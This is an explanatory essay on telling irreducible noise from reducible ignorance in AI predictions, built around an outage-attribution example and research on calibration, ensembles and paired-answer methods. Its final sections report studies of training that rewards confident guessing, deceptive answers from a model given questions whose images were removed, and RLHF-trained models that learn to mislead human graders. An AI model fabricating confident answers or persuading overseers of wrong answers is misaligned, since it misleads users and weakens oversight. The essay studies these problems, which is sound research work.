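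Measuring the same input repeatedly avoids having to judge whether different cases are similar. If engineers run one software change ten times under the same recorded conditions and it crashes the service three times, the recorded conditions don't determine the result. A past outage can't happen again, though, and a rerun would add new evidence about it. The closest substitute is a group of outages that look identical on the surviving evidence. Suppose 200 outages with intact logs share the same timing and file pattern, and the favoured change caused 140 of them. An overseer could then estimate p at 70%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. This is the most convincing source for the 70% in the outage example, as long as outages with missing logs are otherwise like those with intact logs.

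Testing an estimator is awkward when nobody knows the true Bayes error. Most earlier tests used artificial data with known probabilities, where, as Renggli and colleagues point out, one can usually find settings that make an estimator look good. Their alternative is to damage real data by a known amount. If they replace a share ρ of the labels with random choices among C possible answers, a Bayes error of B rises to

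B + ρ(1 − 1/C − B).

Replacing 20% of the outage labels with coin tosses would raise the Bayes error from 12% to 19.6%, and a good estimator's result should rise with it. Ushio and colleagues ran this test on ten ways of calibrating soft labels. Isotonic calibration was among the best on most datasets, while beta calibration did far worse on several. But the test can't detect the problem with the unanimous engineers' labels. Labels that always name the favoured change have a Bayes error of zero, so an estimator that reports zero passes.

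### The Fragile Families Challenge

When the evidence is detailed, there are no longer groups of identical cases. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They had data on 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000, with 12,942 variables per family from interviews, tests and home visits up to the child's ninth birthday. They asked other researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They showed participants the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest to score the predictions. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions.

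Even the best predictions were poor. The organisers measured them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for every family. The best submissions reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A model with only four variables, three about the mother when the child was born and one earlier measure of the outcome, did almost as well.

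Percentage accuracy would have hidden this. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Someone who predicted "no eviction" for every family would be right about 94% of the time without knowing anything about any of them. An overseer who sees a high ceiling on accuracy should check how much of it comes from one answer being common.

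The teams used very different methods, yet for every outcome the two most dissimilar submissions were closer to each other than the best one was to the truth. All the teams tended to miss on the same families. This makes it unlikely that one team's mistake explains the result, but it doesn't show that the teams had reached the best accuracy the evidence allows. They all worked from the same data, which had too few examples, and could all have missed the same pattern. In a report on the results from Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020), Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said that either luck "plays a major role in people's lives" or social scientists' theories lack important variables.

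Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the problem in two. Take all the children who look identical on the 12,942 variables. The best prediction for any of them is the group's average grade. A prediction can go wrong because the child differs from that average (irreducible error) or because the algorithm has misjudged the average (learning error). Averaged over everyone, the two add up exactly:

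expected squared error = average variance within groups + average squared error in estimating the group averages.

This is the counterpart of the Bayes error for numerical answers. A better algorithm can reduce only the second term.

To find the sources of the errors, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades the best algorithm had predicted badly. Some children had been affected by events after the last measurement. One girl's father had died, and her mother had become depressed. A boy at an online school spent the term playing video games in the basement and reported a grade average of 1.75, when the algorithm had predicted 3.15. Other causes already existed, but no survey question had captured them. For example, an elderly neighbour got one girl ready for school each morning. Still other causes had been measured too crudely. One girl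 described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the most negative answer on the form, but the two had had physical fights.

There are also good reasons to expect a large learning error. The algorithms had 2,121 examples of children's grades to learn from. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, there would be 500,500 quantities to estimate. Collecting more variables could reduce the irreducible error but increase the learning error.

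Lundberg and colleagues don't measure how large either part is. They identify plausible causes from interviews, but they picked the cases partly because the predictions had failed, and hindsight makes it easy to find an explanation for a bad school year. The best R² for grades, 0.19, is therefore a lower bound on what these data allow, and how much more is achievable remains unknown. Any AI's score is likewise a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy, unless luck or leakage inflated it.

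### A ceiling for particular evidence, cases and labels

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling such outcomes unpredictable. They argue that an error is irreducible only relative to a given set of information, and that nobody can know what future researchers will be able to measure. New sources of evidence keep appearing. For example, *Large language models predict cognition and education* uses essays that people born in Britain in 1958 wrote as children, and reports predictions close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. Yan and Rahal's objection is fair against anyone who treats 0.19 as a fact about childhood, but it has less force against Lundberg and colleagues, who already say that irreducible error falls only when the task changes.

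The 88% ceiling therefore needs recalculating whenever the evidence or the mix of cases changes. If a backup turned up with 100 of the lost logs, the Bayes error would fall to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The ceiling would rise to 91%, and an AI that still scored 88% would be 3 points below it. If 60% of outages lose their logs next year, the ceiling drops to 82%, and an AI whose score falls from 88% to 82% is still at the ceiling and has not got worse.

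The choice of labels can matter even more. Suppose the company fills the gaps in its records with the engineers' best guess at the cause of each of the 400 outages. An AI that always names the favoured change would then score 100% but be wrong about the real cause of roughly 120 of them.

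## Telling noise from ignorance

If an AI gives the favoured change a 70% probability in every one of the 400 outages without logs, its overseer can't tell from those answers alone whether anyone could do better. The list of changed files might contain a pattern that settles every case, but an AI that had missed it would still arrive at 70%, because that is how often the favoured change is to blame. Further training could remove every error if there is such a pattern, but would achieve nothing if nobody could do better.

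### Splitting the entropy

The standard way to separate the two uses several predictors instead of one. An ensemble is a set of models that developers train separately on the same task, so that disagreement between members shows where the training data left room for different conclusions. Let p_m be the probabilities that member m gives to the possible answers, and p̄ the average over all members. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy and a certainty has 0. Now pick a member M at random and draw an answer Y from its probabilities. The uncertainty about that answer has two parts:

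H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) + I(Y; M).

The first part is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows which member the answer came from, and it stands for noise. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the member, which is how much that knowledge reduces the uncertainty. It stands for ignorance. The equation follows from the definition of mutual information:

I(Y; M) = average over m of Σ p_m(y) log₂ [p_m(y) / p̄(y)].

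Splitting the logarithm of the fraction into two terms gives minus the average of H(p_m) from the first and H(p̄) from the second.

Suppose every member of an ensemble gives a 70% probability that the favoured change caused the outage. The total entropy is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits. Each member's own entropy is also 0.88 bits, so all the uncertainty counts as noise. In a second ensemble, 70% of the members are certain that the favoured change caused the outage and 30% are certain that the other one did. The average is still 70%, so the total entropy is still 0.88 bits. But each member is certain and has no entropy of its own, so all the uncertainty counts as ignorance.

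This arithmetic correctly separates noise from ignorance about the outages only if the ensemble's members disagree wherever they lack knowledge. If they all miss the same pattern, they will all predict 70%, and the formula will count their shared ignorance as noise. Something similar happened in the Fragile Families Challenge, where the 160 teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth.

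### Why one answer per question is not enough

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use X-rays to illustrate the problem. For each scan in a large group, a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which are which. If each scan comes with one doctor's verdict and no scan appears twice, about half the verdicts are yes in either case, so a million more such scans wouldn't reveal which is true.

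A better model might find the feature that separates the clear cases, and checking it against ordinary labels would then show that it is more accurate. But such a feature may exist even if nobody finds it.

Stricter calibration checks don't solve this problem. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) considers models that give a spread of probabilities for each question, as an ensemble does. It requires that, among questions with the same spread, the average of the spread match how often the outcome occurs. An overseer can check this with ordinary labels. But the requirement covers only the average, so a model that gave exactly 70%, with no spread, for all 400 outages would pass whether or not it had missed a pattern in the files.

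Developers might hope to train a model to report the right spread, much as they train models to report the right probability, by choosing a suitable loss (the penalty that training tries to minimise). Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that common choices fail. Suppose the model reports a spread of probabilities with mean m and variance v, and the loss is the average squared error over that spread. If the outcome is y, which is 1 or 0, the loss comes to

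(m − y)² + v.

The variance adds to the loss whatever the outcome, so the best report has no spread. An AI that had missed the pattern and honestly reported "certainly one or certainly the other, 70 to 30" would lose 0.42 per outage on average, but only 0.21 if it reported a plain 70%. Similarly, after ten coin tosses with seven heads, the loss is lowest for a model that reports with complete certainty that the coin lands heads exactly 70% of the time, which is as certain as it would be after ten thousand tosses.

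A common fix adds a penalty for departing from complete uncertainty, but the ignorance a model reports then depends heavily on the weight the developer gives that penalty. Bengs and colleagues simulated this, scoring reported ignorance from 0, for one exact probability, to about 10, for no idea at all. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the best report scored 0 with a weight of 0.00001, 4.9 with a weight of 0.1 and 8.2 with a weight of 10. They prove that a weight can be too small for the model ever to report ignorance, or so large that the model never becomes certain, however much data it gets. Their proofs leave open a range in between, although they expect tighter bounds to narrow it.

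Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a training target. Developers can train a
 probability against outcomes, but they have no "true" amount of ignorance to compare a spread with. The amount also depends on which models the developer considers. Allowing more flexible models increases it, because more models then fit the same data.

### Two answers per question

A second doctor makes the X-ray problem easy, because two independent verdicts on the same scan conflict half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if every scan is clear.

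The same would hold for the outages if each could happen twice with the same surviving evidence and the cause drawn independently each time. If the favoured change is 70% likely to be the cause in every outage, the two causes match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. If the evidence determines the cause in every outage, they always match. When the true probabilities average 0.7 and have variance v, the causes match with probability 0.58 + 2v, so we can calculate the variance from the rate of agreement. The table adds an intermediate case.

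| True probability for the favoured change | Total entropy | Noise | Ignorance of an AI that always says 70% | Two draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% in every outage | 0.88 bits | 0.88 | 0 | 58% |
| 90% in half, 50% in half | 0.88 bits | 0.73 | 0.15 | 66% |
| 100% in 70% of outages, 0% in the rest | 0.88 bits | 0 | 0.88 | 100% |

Removing ignorance doesn't always make an AI more accurate. In the intermediate case, an AI that learned to tell the two kinds of outage apart would still be right 70% of the time, because the favoured change is at least as likely as the other in both kinds. Its probabilities would improve, with the average squared error falling from 0.21 to 0.17, but an overseer who looked only at accuracy would miss this.

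Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn the idea into a training method. They train a model to predict two independent answers to each question and let it see the first answer while it predicts the second. A student who knows the material gains nothing by copying from a neighbour, and a model that already has the right probabilities gains nothing from seeing the first answer. The researchers measure how much the model "cheats" with

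V = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)],

where p(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y, and p(y | y) is the probability it gives to y after seeing y as the first answer. If the 70% is all noise, the first answer changes nothing and V is 0. If it is all ignorance, the first answer settles the second and V is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the variance of the true probabilities among the questions the model treats alike. V is therefore the kind of target that Bengs and colleagues found missing, though only for ignorance in this narrower sense. V also gives a margin of error. When V is 0.0005, for example, the model's probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one for at least 95% of such questions. For questions with two possible answers, a separate set of paired answers can give a valid margin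 even if the model is badly calibrated.

A related guarantee covers what the researchers call statistical hallucinations, answers that the real process would never give. The ratio p(y) / p(y | y) is the confidence score, and the rate of such hallucinations is at most one minus the average score. The error rate can be higher. If the 70% is all noise, the score is 1, but an AI that always names the favoured change is wrong about 120 of the 400 outages. Those answers don't count as hallucinations, because on that evidence either change could have been the cause.

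Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs that had each been labelled by about 50 people, training networks to predict the labels of two people at a time. Their best network estimated its average squared error at 0.054, when the actual error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks estimated 0.014, when its actual error was 0.053. They then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture. The ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 while its actual error rose to 0.148, so its members were making similar predictions about things they had not learned. The paired network estimated its error at 0.153, when the actual error was 0.150.

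The method also worked on text, but less cleanly. The researchers trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π, such as whether a digit is even or how it is spelled. For most groups of statements, the share of false ones stayed within the guaranteed limit. But some confidence scores were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few exceeded 10,000. Calibrating predictions is much harder for whole sentences than for ten kinds of picture.

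Two answers per question reveal only the average and variance of the true probabilities. A set of outages split evenly between 90% and 50% produces the same agreement rate as one in which 31% of the outages are certain and the rest have a probability of about 57%. The difference matters to an overseer because almost a third of the cases in the second set can be settled. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues extend the method to any number k of answers per question. Their standard, higher-order calibration, requires the model's spread of probabilities to match the actual spread among the questions it treats alike. A model that meets this standard estimates the noise correctly on average over those questions.

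With k answers collected per question, the distance from this standard is at most the calibration error the overseer can measure plus the number of possible answers divided by 2√k. For a question with two possible answers, the added term is 0.1 when 100 answers are collected. When only two are collected, it is 0.71, so the bound guarantees very little about the full spread. Two collected answers are still enough to estimate noise measured as p(1 − p), because its average is half the rate at which the two disagree, but estimating noise measured as entropy takes more.

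An overseer can apply this to an existing model without retraining it. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues sorted the same photographs into 100 groups by the model's top answer and its confidence, then used people's labels on half the photographs to learn the spread within each group. On the other half, the estimates of noise improved as k rose, and raising k above two clearly helped. The images the method marked as mostly ignorance showed objects from odd angles or in tight close-up, and people recognised them easily. Those it marked as mostly noise were mainly blurred or ambiguous, though one showed a cat in someone's arms and had divided the annotators for no obvious reason.

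### Tests on language models

Noise and ignorance are harder to separate in a language model because it can word one answer in many ways, and each wording gets only part of the probability. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes semantic entropy, a measure that groups several answers to the same question by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. This accounts for differences in wording but still doesn't separate noise from ignorance. An AI that names the favoured change in 70% of its answers has a semantic entropy of 0.88 bits whether or not it has missed something.

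Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Only one country can follow "Vänern is the largest lake in", but many words could follow "Vänern is". The researchers collected tokens that a small model was unsure about and checked how sure a larger model was. They counted the small model's uncertainty as ignorance if the larger model was nearly certain, and as noise if it was just as unsure. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the small model's internal activations to predict the category without the larger model.

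The probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen case of ignorance above a randomly chosen case of noise. Guessing would score 0.5. With LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, a probe trained on Wikipedia articles scored 0.93 on new articles and 0.79 on computer code. The small model's entropy alone scored 0.54, so its activations contain information about what is knowable that is missing from its entropy. These figures leave out tokens on which the larger model was only moderately sure. Accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75% when those tokens were included.

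A second test doesn't need a larger model. The researchers took a prompt, added one of the model's own guesses, and placed the result before the original prompt as if it were a separate document. They expected the model to copy the guess if it was ignorant and to ignore the guess if many continuations were acceptable. The idea resembles Johnson and colleagues' cheating, except that nobody trained the model to copy only when copying helps. The results were correspondingly weaker, with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.71 on LLaMA models and no better than chance on Pythia, another model family.

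Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues suggest that such classifiers could help with scalable oversight. The "noise" category is a serious weakness for that purpose because, as the researchers acknowledge, it also contains everything that neither model knows. If both models are unsure which change caused an outage, the method classifies the uncertainty as noise, even if a pattern in the files would reveal the cause. An open mathematical problem would be classified the same way until some model solved it. The probe can therefore show that a better model could answer a question, but not that a question is unanswerable. The method also needs a larger model for comparison, which the developers of the most capable model don't have.

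Later work has not removed these difficulties. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) observes that existing methods need many runs of the same large model and often conflate the two kinds of uncertainty when models generate text. It proposes using small draft models to estimate the large model's ignorance. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues note in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) that nobody has a practical way to compute the mutual-information term for models of this size. They instead estimate ignorance from how strongly a probability responds to small changes in the model's parameters.

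Grünefeld and colleagues tracked this measure of ignorance and two measures of noise through models' written solutions to school mathematics problems and logic puzzles. Together, the measures predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUC of up to 0.81. Separately, the noise measures did slightly better than the ignorance measure. That is odd because a school mathematics problem has one right answer, so any uncertainty about the answer is ignorance. A likely explanation is that the researchers calculated the noise from a single setting of the model's parameters. With only one setting, there is no disagreement between settings to subtract, so what they label noise also includes the model's ignorance.

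*The illusion of certainty* (Tomov and colleagues, 2025), cited in *ProbabilityBench* (2026), concludes that uncertainty quantification for language models "fails under ambiguity". This could happen when a method treats varied answers as a sign of ignorance. If an AI is asked to name one of the two changes made before an outage, it may name each half the time. Its answers then have 1 bit of entropy, but it isn't ignorant, since both are right. If it is asked which change caused the outage and has no idea, it may also name each half the time. The method would correctly detect ignorance on this second question, but would also wrongly report it on the first.

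Researchers also disagree about which category ambiguity belongs in. Hou and colleagues (2024) rewrite an unclear question in several clearer ways and measure how much the uncertainty falls. They classify the uncertainty this removes as noise, because it comes from the question rather than from the model. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, object that noise is irreducible by definition, yet a user can remove ambiguity by explaining what they meant. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) replaces the two-way split with separate categories for ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge, and randomness in how the model picks its words. This division seems more useful to an overseer, because an ambiguous question needs rewording and a gap in knowledge needs training or research.

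### Noise relative to what

Like Hüllermeier and Waegeman, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object more generally that the distinction depends on the setting and is clear only "within the confines of a model of analysis". They propose to define ignorance as the uncertainty that an available experiment can reduce, and to measure it by the expected information gain, the entropy before the experiment minus the average entropy after it.

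By this definition, whether the 0.88 bits of uncertainty about an outage are noise or ignorance depends on what engineers can do to learn more. If they can restore the log from a backup, the expected gain is 0.88 bits and all the uncertainty is ignorance. If they can only train the AI on more outages, and it already gives the right probability for the surviving evidence, the gain is zero and all the uncertainty is noise. Suppose instead that they can rerun the favoured change on a copy of the system, which crashes 90% of the time if that change was the cause and 20% of the time if it wasn't. A crash would raise the probability that the change was the cause from 70% to 91%, and no crash would lower it to 23%. The expected gain is 0.35 bits, so about two-fifths of the uncertainty is reducible.

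The objection is right, but the distinction is still useful. The objection means that a figure for noise is incomplete until someone states what evidence was assumed and what could still be done to get more. In pair prediction, noise is whatever varies between two answers to the same question, so the result already depends on how much evidence the question includes.

### A cause that happened only once

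*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes ignorance as uncertainty that more knowledge, such as extra training data, can reduce. When an outage's log has been overwritten, uncertainty about the cause is still a form of ignorance, because the outage had a definite cause. But it doesn't fit the survey's description, because no training or computation can now supply the answer, so the overseer has to treat it as noise.

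The methods that use two answers don't apply directly, because the outage happened once and has one cause. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for medical outcomes, which occur once per patient. Copying the one recorded outcome doesn't help. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025), which extends pair prediction to numerical quantities, proves that a model trained on duplicates attributes all its uncertainty to ignorance, since the two copies always match. If an overseer duplicated the recorded causes of past outages in this way, V would be 0.21 even where the surviving evidence supports no more than 70%, and the overseer would conclude that training could eliminate every error.

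A second engineer can only give another opinion about the same cause, but that opinion can still be informative if the engineers saw something the AI did not. Johnson and colleagues tested a case like this in a simple game, where a model learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts. The experts always knew which patch was unsafe, but the model could see it only half the time. Since any two experts avoid the same patch, the model could cheat by using one expert's route to predict another's, and its cheating revealed when it was missing information. The researchers used this to reject risky routes in favour of safe ones. Two engineers who had both read a log before it disappeared would agree in the same way, and their agreement would show that an answer had once been available.

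The closest thing to a second draw for any of the 400 outages is another outage that looks the same. In the test set with hidden logs, the overseer can pair outages that match on all the remaining evidence and count how often the favoured change is to blame in both or in neither. If the AI's 70% reflected only noise, that would happen in about 58% of pairs. A much higher rate would mean that some of the AI's uncertainty is ignorance that training could remove. With 200 separate pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so 66% agreement would be fairly strong evidence of a missed pattern.

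The overseer has to match outages by their evidence. If the overseer pairs two outages because the AI gave both 70%, the pairs will agree about 58% of the time even when the files settle every case, because the two outages may fall on different sides of the pattern. Matching the evidence imperfectly pushes the rate towards 58% for the same reason. So a high rate of agreement can show that the AI has more to learn, but a rate of 58% can't rule that out.

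An overseer who finds 58% after careful matching can reasonably accept 70% as the best available answer for the outages with lost logs, if those outages resemble the ones in the test. If the AI's stated confidence on them later rises to 95% with no new evidence, training has most likely made it more confident without teaching it anything about the causes.

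## How training rewards confident guessing

A model that names a cause for every outage whose logs were lost may have started making things up before anyone graded its answers, because pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, already produces false statements. Mistakes in the training text only partly explain this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a well-fitted model can make false statements even if every sentence it learned from was true.

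### False statements from true text

The proof compares writing a statement with judging one. Suppose there are |V| valid statements and |E| plausible errors, and someone sets a quiz. Half the items are valid statements, which appear as often as they do in the training text, and half are random errors. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so it can take the quiz by accepting a statement if its probability is above 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that

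error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where the error rate is how often the model's own statements are false and δ is a measure of poor calibration.

The factor of two is easiest to see when the model wrongly accepts an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but a model that accepts it also generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. For valid statements that the model wrongly rejects, the argument also relies on calibration. A well-calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. The valid ones have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of this low-probability output consists of errors.

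Calibration here refers to the probabilities a model assigns to texts, not the confidence it states in words. The calibration error δ should be small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better just by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never be wrong, but it would predict text very badly and have a large δ.

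The misclassification rate is high for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn grammar from examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. That share is an estimate of how much the text leaves out, based on a method that goes back to Alan Turing. When a birthday is missing from the text, the model has learned that a date should come next but not which date.

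In full, the bound for such arbitrary facts holds with probability at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are single mentions, and |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday). If s is 20% and δ is 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion.

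The result assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, that there is only one way to write it, and that people ask about things in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if either of the last two assumptions fails. Errors should be rarer if the answers follow a pattern. The bound is only a minimum. For example, models often invent references to publications, even though most titles appear many times in the training text. The researchers suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

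A missing birthday is a case of ignorance, since a register somewhere has the date. The first bound guarantees nothing for an outage with two suspect changes, because |V|/|E| is at least 1. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions. With two options, it equals the misclassification rate of the best classifier that this type of model can provide. If the model can't tell the 400 lost-log outages apart, that rate is 30%, the same as the ideal reasoner's error rate. This bound applies to how often a model is wrong when it has to answer. Later training largely determines whether it answers at all and how sure it sounds.

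### Grading answers as right or wrong

Developers can teach a pretrained model to answer "I don't know", but right-or-wrong grading discourages it. In the test set where engineers have hidden 400 of the logs, the grader has the correct cause of every outage and gives 1 point for naming it and 0 for anything else. On an outage with a hidden log, naming the favoured change scores 0.7 on average and abstaining scores 0. If the model names the favoured change with probability q and otherwise abstains, its average reward is 0.7q, which is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the model towards always guessing. If the guess had only a 1% chance of being right, the average reward would be 0.01q, and training would push in the same direction, but more slowly. Some answer always has a chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice under this grading.

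An AI that always answers can expect to score 88% on the 1,000 outages, while one that abstains whenever the log is hidden scores 60%, although both know the same things. The grader also has no reason to give "probably the first change" more credit than "the first change", so training doesn't encourage the more honest wording. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to students bluffing in exams, where "September 30" might earn a mark and "sometime in autumn" would not.

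Two OpenAI models showed the effect when Kalai and colleagues tested them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers asked the questions once without mentioning the scoring and once with an instruction to guess when unsure.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
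| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

An accuracy leaderboard would put o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini in the first comparison, although o4-mini was wrong more than three times as often. When GPT-5-mini answered, it was right 43% of the time, against 21% for o4-mini. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess put it ahead, but fewer than one in ten of its additional answers can have been right unless its earlier answers also changed. SimpleQA questions all have known answers, so GPT-5-mini abstained because it lacked the answers, but the incentive to guess would be the same if nobody could know them.

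Accuracy scores can also discourage developers from reducing errors, because a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a method that prevents many wrong answers but loses some right ones. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four models made fewer errors but also became less accurate. The reported scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% of questions, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%.

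Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by four prominent leaderboards in 2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that admits ignorance might score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors might score 5 or 6.

This survey covers tests, not the rewards that companies use in training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests still shape models because developers choose data, model designs and training methods based on test scores. That is plausible, but the survey doesn't measure the size of the effect. Experiments that compare models before and after training provide better evidence.

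### What happens to "I don't know"

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A right answer earned 1, and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave that reply to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Refusal rates fell substantially for all four models on three sets of unanswerable questions, ending at 2% or less in nine of the twelve cases.

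The researchers made one of the three sets by having another model, o3-mini, alter solvable problems. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the rest average 35 7/17. The altered version leaves out "starting with 1", so more than one answer fits. The list could run from 1 to 69 with 7 erased, or from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. After ordinary training, a model assumed without basis that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

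The damage was largely reversible. Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Three of the four models then refused to answer between 79% and 85% of the human-written unanswerable word problems, and at least 70% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The smallest model refused only 4% of the word problems and needed a larger share of altered problems to improve. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by no more than 5 percentage points, but it fell by up to 10 on one set of 40 problems.

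The model would not have done well in this training by refusing every problem. If a tenth of the problems are unanswerable and the model can solve half of the others, refusing everything earns an average reward of 0.1 per problem, while answering everything earns 0.45. To gain from refusing, the model has to recognise at least some of the unanswerable problems. However, two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and judged only 87% of them correct. Some of the training may therefore have rewarded the model for giving up on solvable problems, which is one of the sorting errors an overseer has to avoid.

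*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of questions, drawing on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some ask about things nobody knows, some rest on false premises, and others lack essential details. The researchers created some of this last group by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models from which they were built. The reasoning models abstained less, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Both reasoning models had learned by imitating other models' written reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a reward.

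Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of training by testing Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a version from each training stage. The early stages, which used example answers and then preference data (pairs of answers with the better one marked), mostly increased abstention, but reduced it on questions with missing details. The last stage, which rewarded answers that software could check, reduced abstention. So training doesn't always increase guessing, and the type of reward seems to matter. The language model that judged which replies counted as abstentions agreed with people's labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models should be treated with caution.

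The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. An overseer who reads only the final answer would miss this doubt.

OpenAI tested a simpler case by removing every image from a set of questions about charts. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the o3 model gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, while the later gpt-5-thinking did so 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including requests with missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

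The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this training. The improvement was also uneven. On AbstentionBench, o3 abstained on 44% of the questions where it should have, and gpt-5-thinking on only 53%. Rewarding honesty about one kind of missing evidence may do much less for honesty about other kinds. The 2026 tests with invented languages showed that the problem remained.

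### Graders who cannot check

In all these training experiments, someone knew which answers were right or which questions had no answer. For the real outages with lost logs, nobody knows the cause, so the grader can reward only what looks right. Suppose the grader approves 80% of detailed accounts of how one change brought the service down, but only 50% of reports that say "70% likely, and no record can confirm it". Training will then make the detailed accounts more common, whether or not they are true.

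Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in models that are now very old. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains one model to predict people's ratings and uses its predictions to reward another. The researchers trained a small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. People who could read the story then had up to three minutes to judge the answer. When the reward came from general preference ratings, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while accuracy barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 47% of its answers before training and 70% after.

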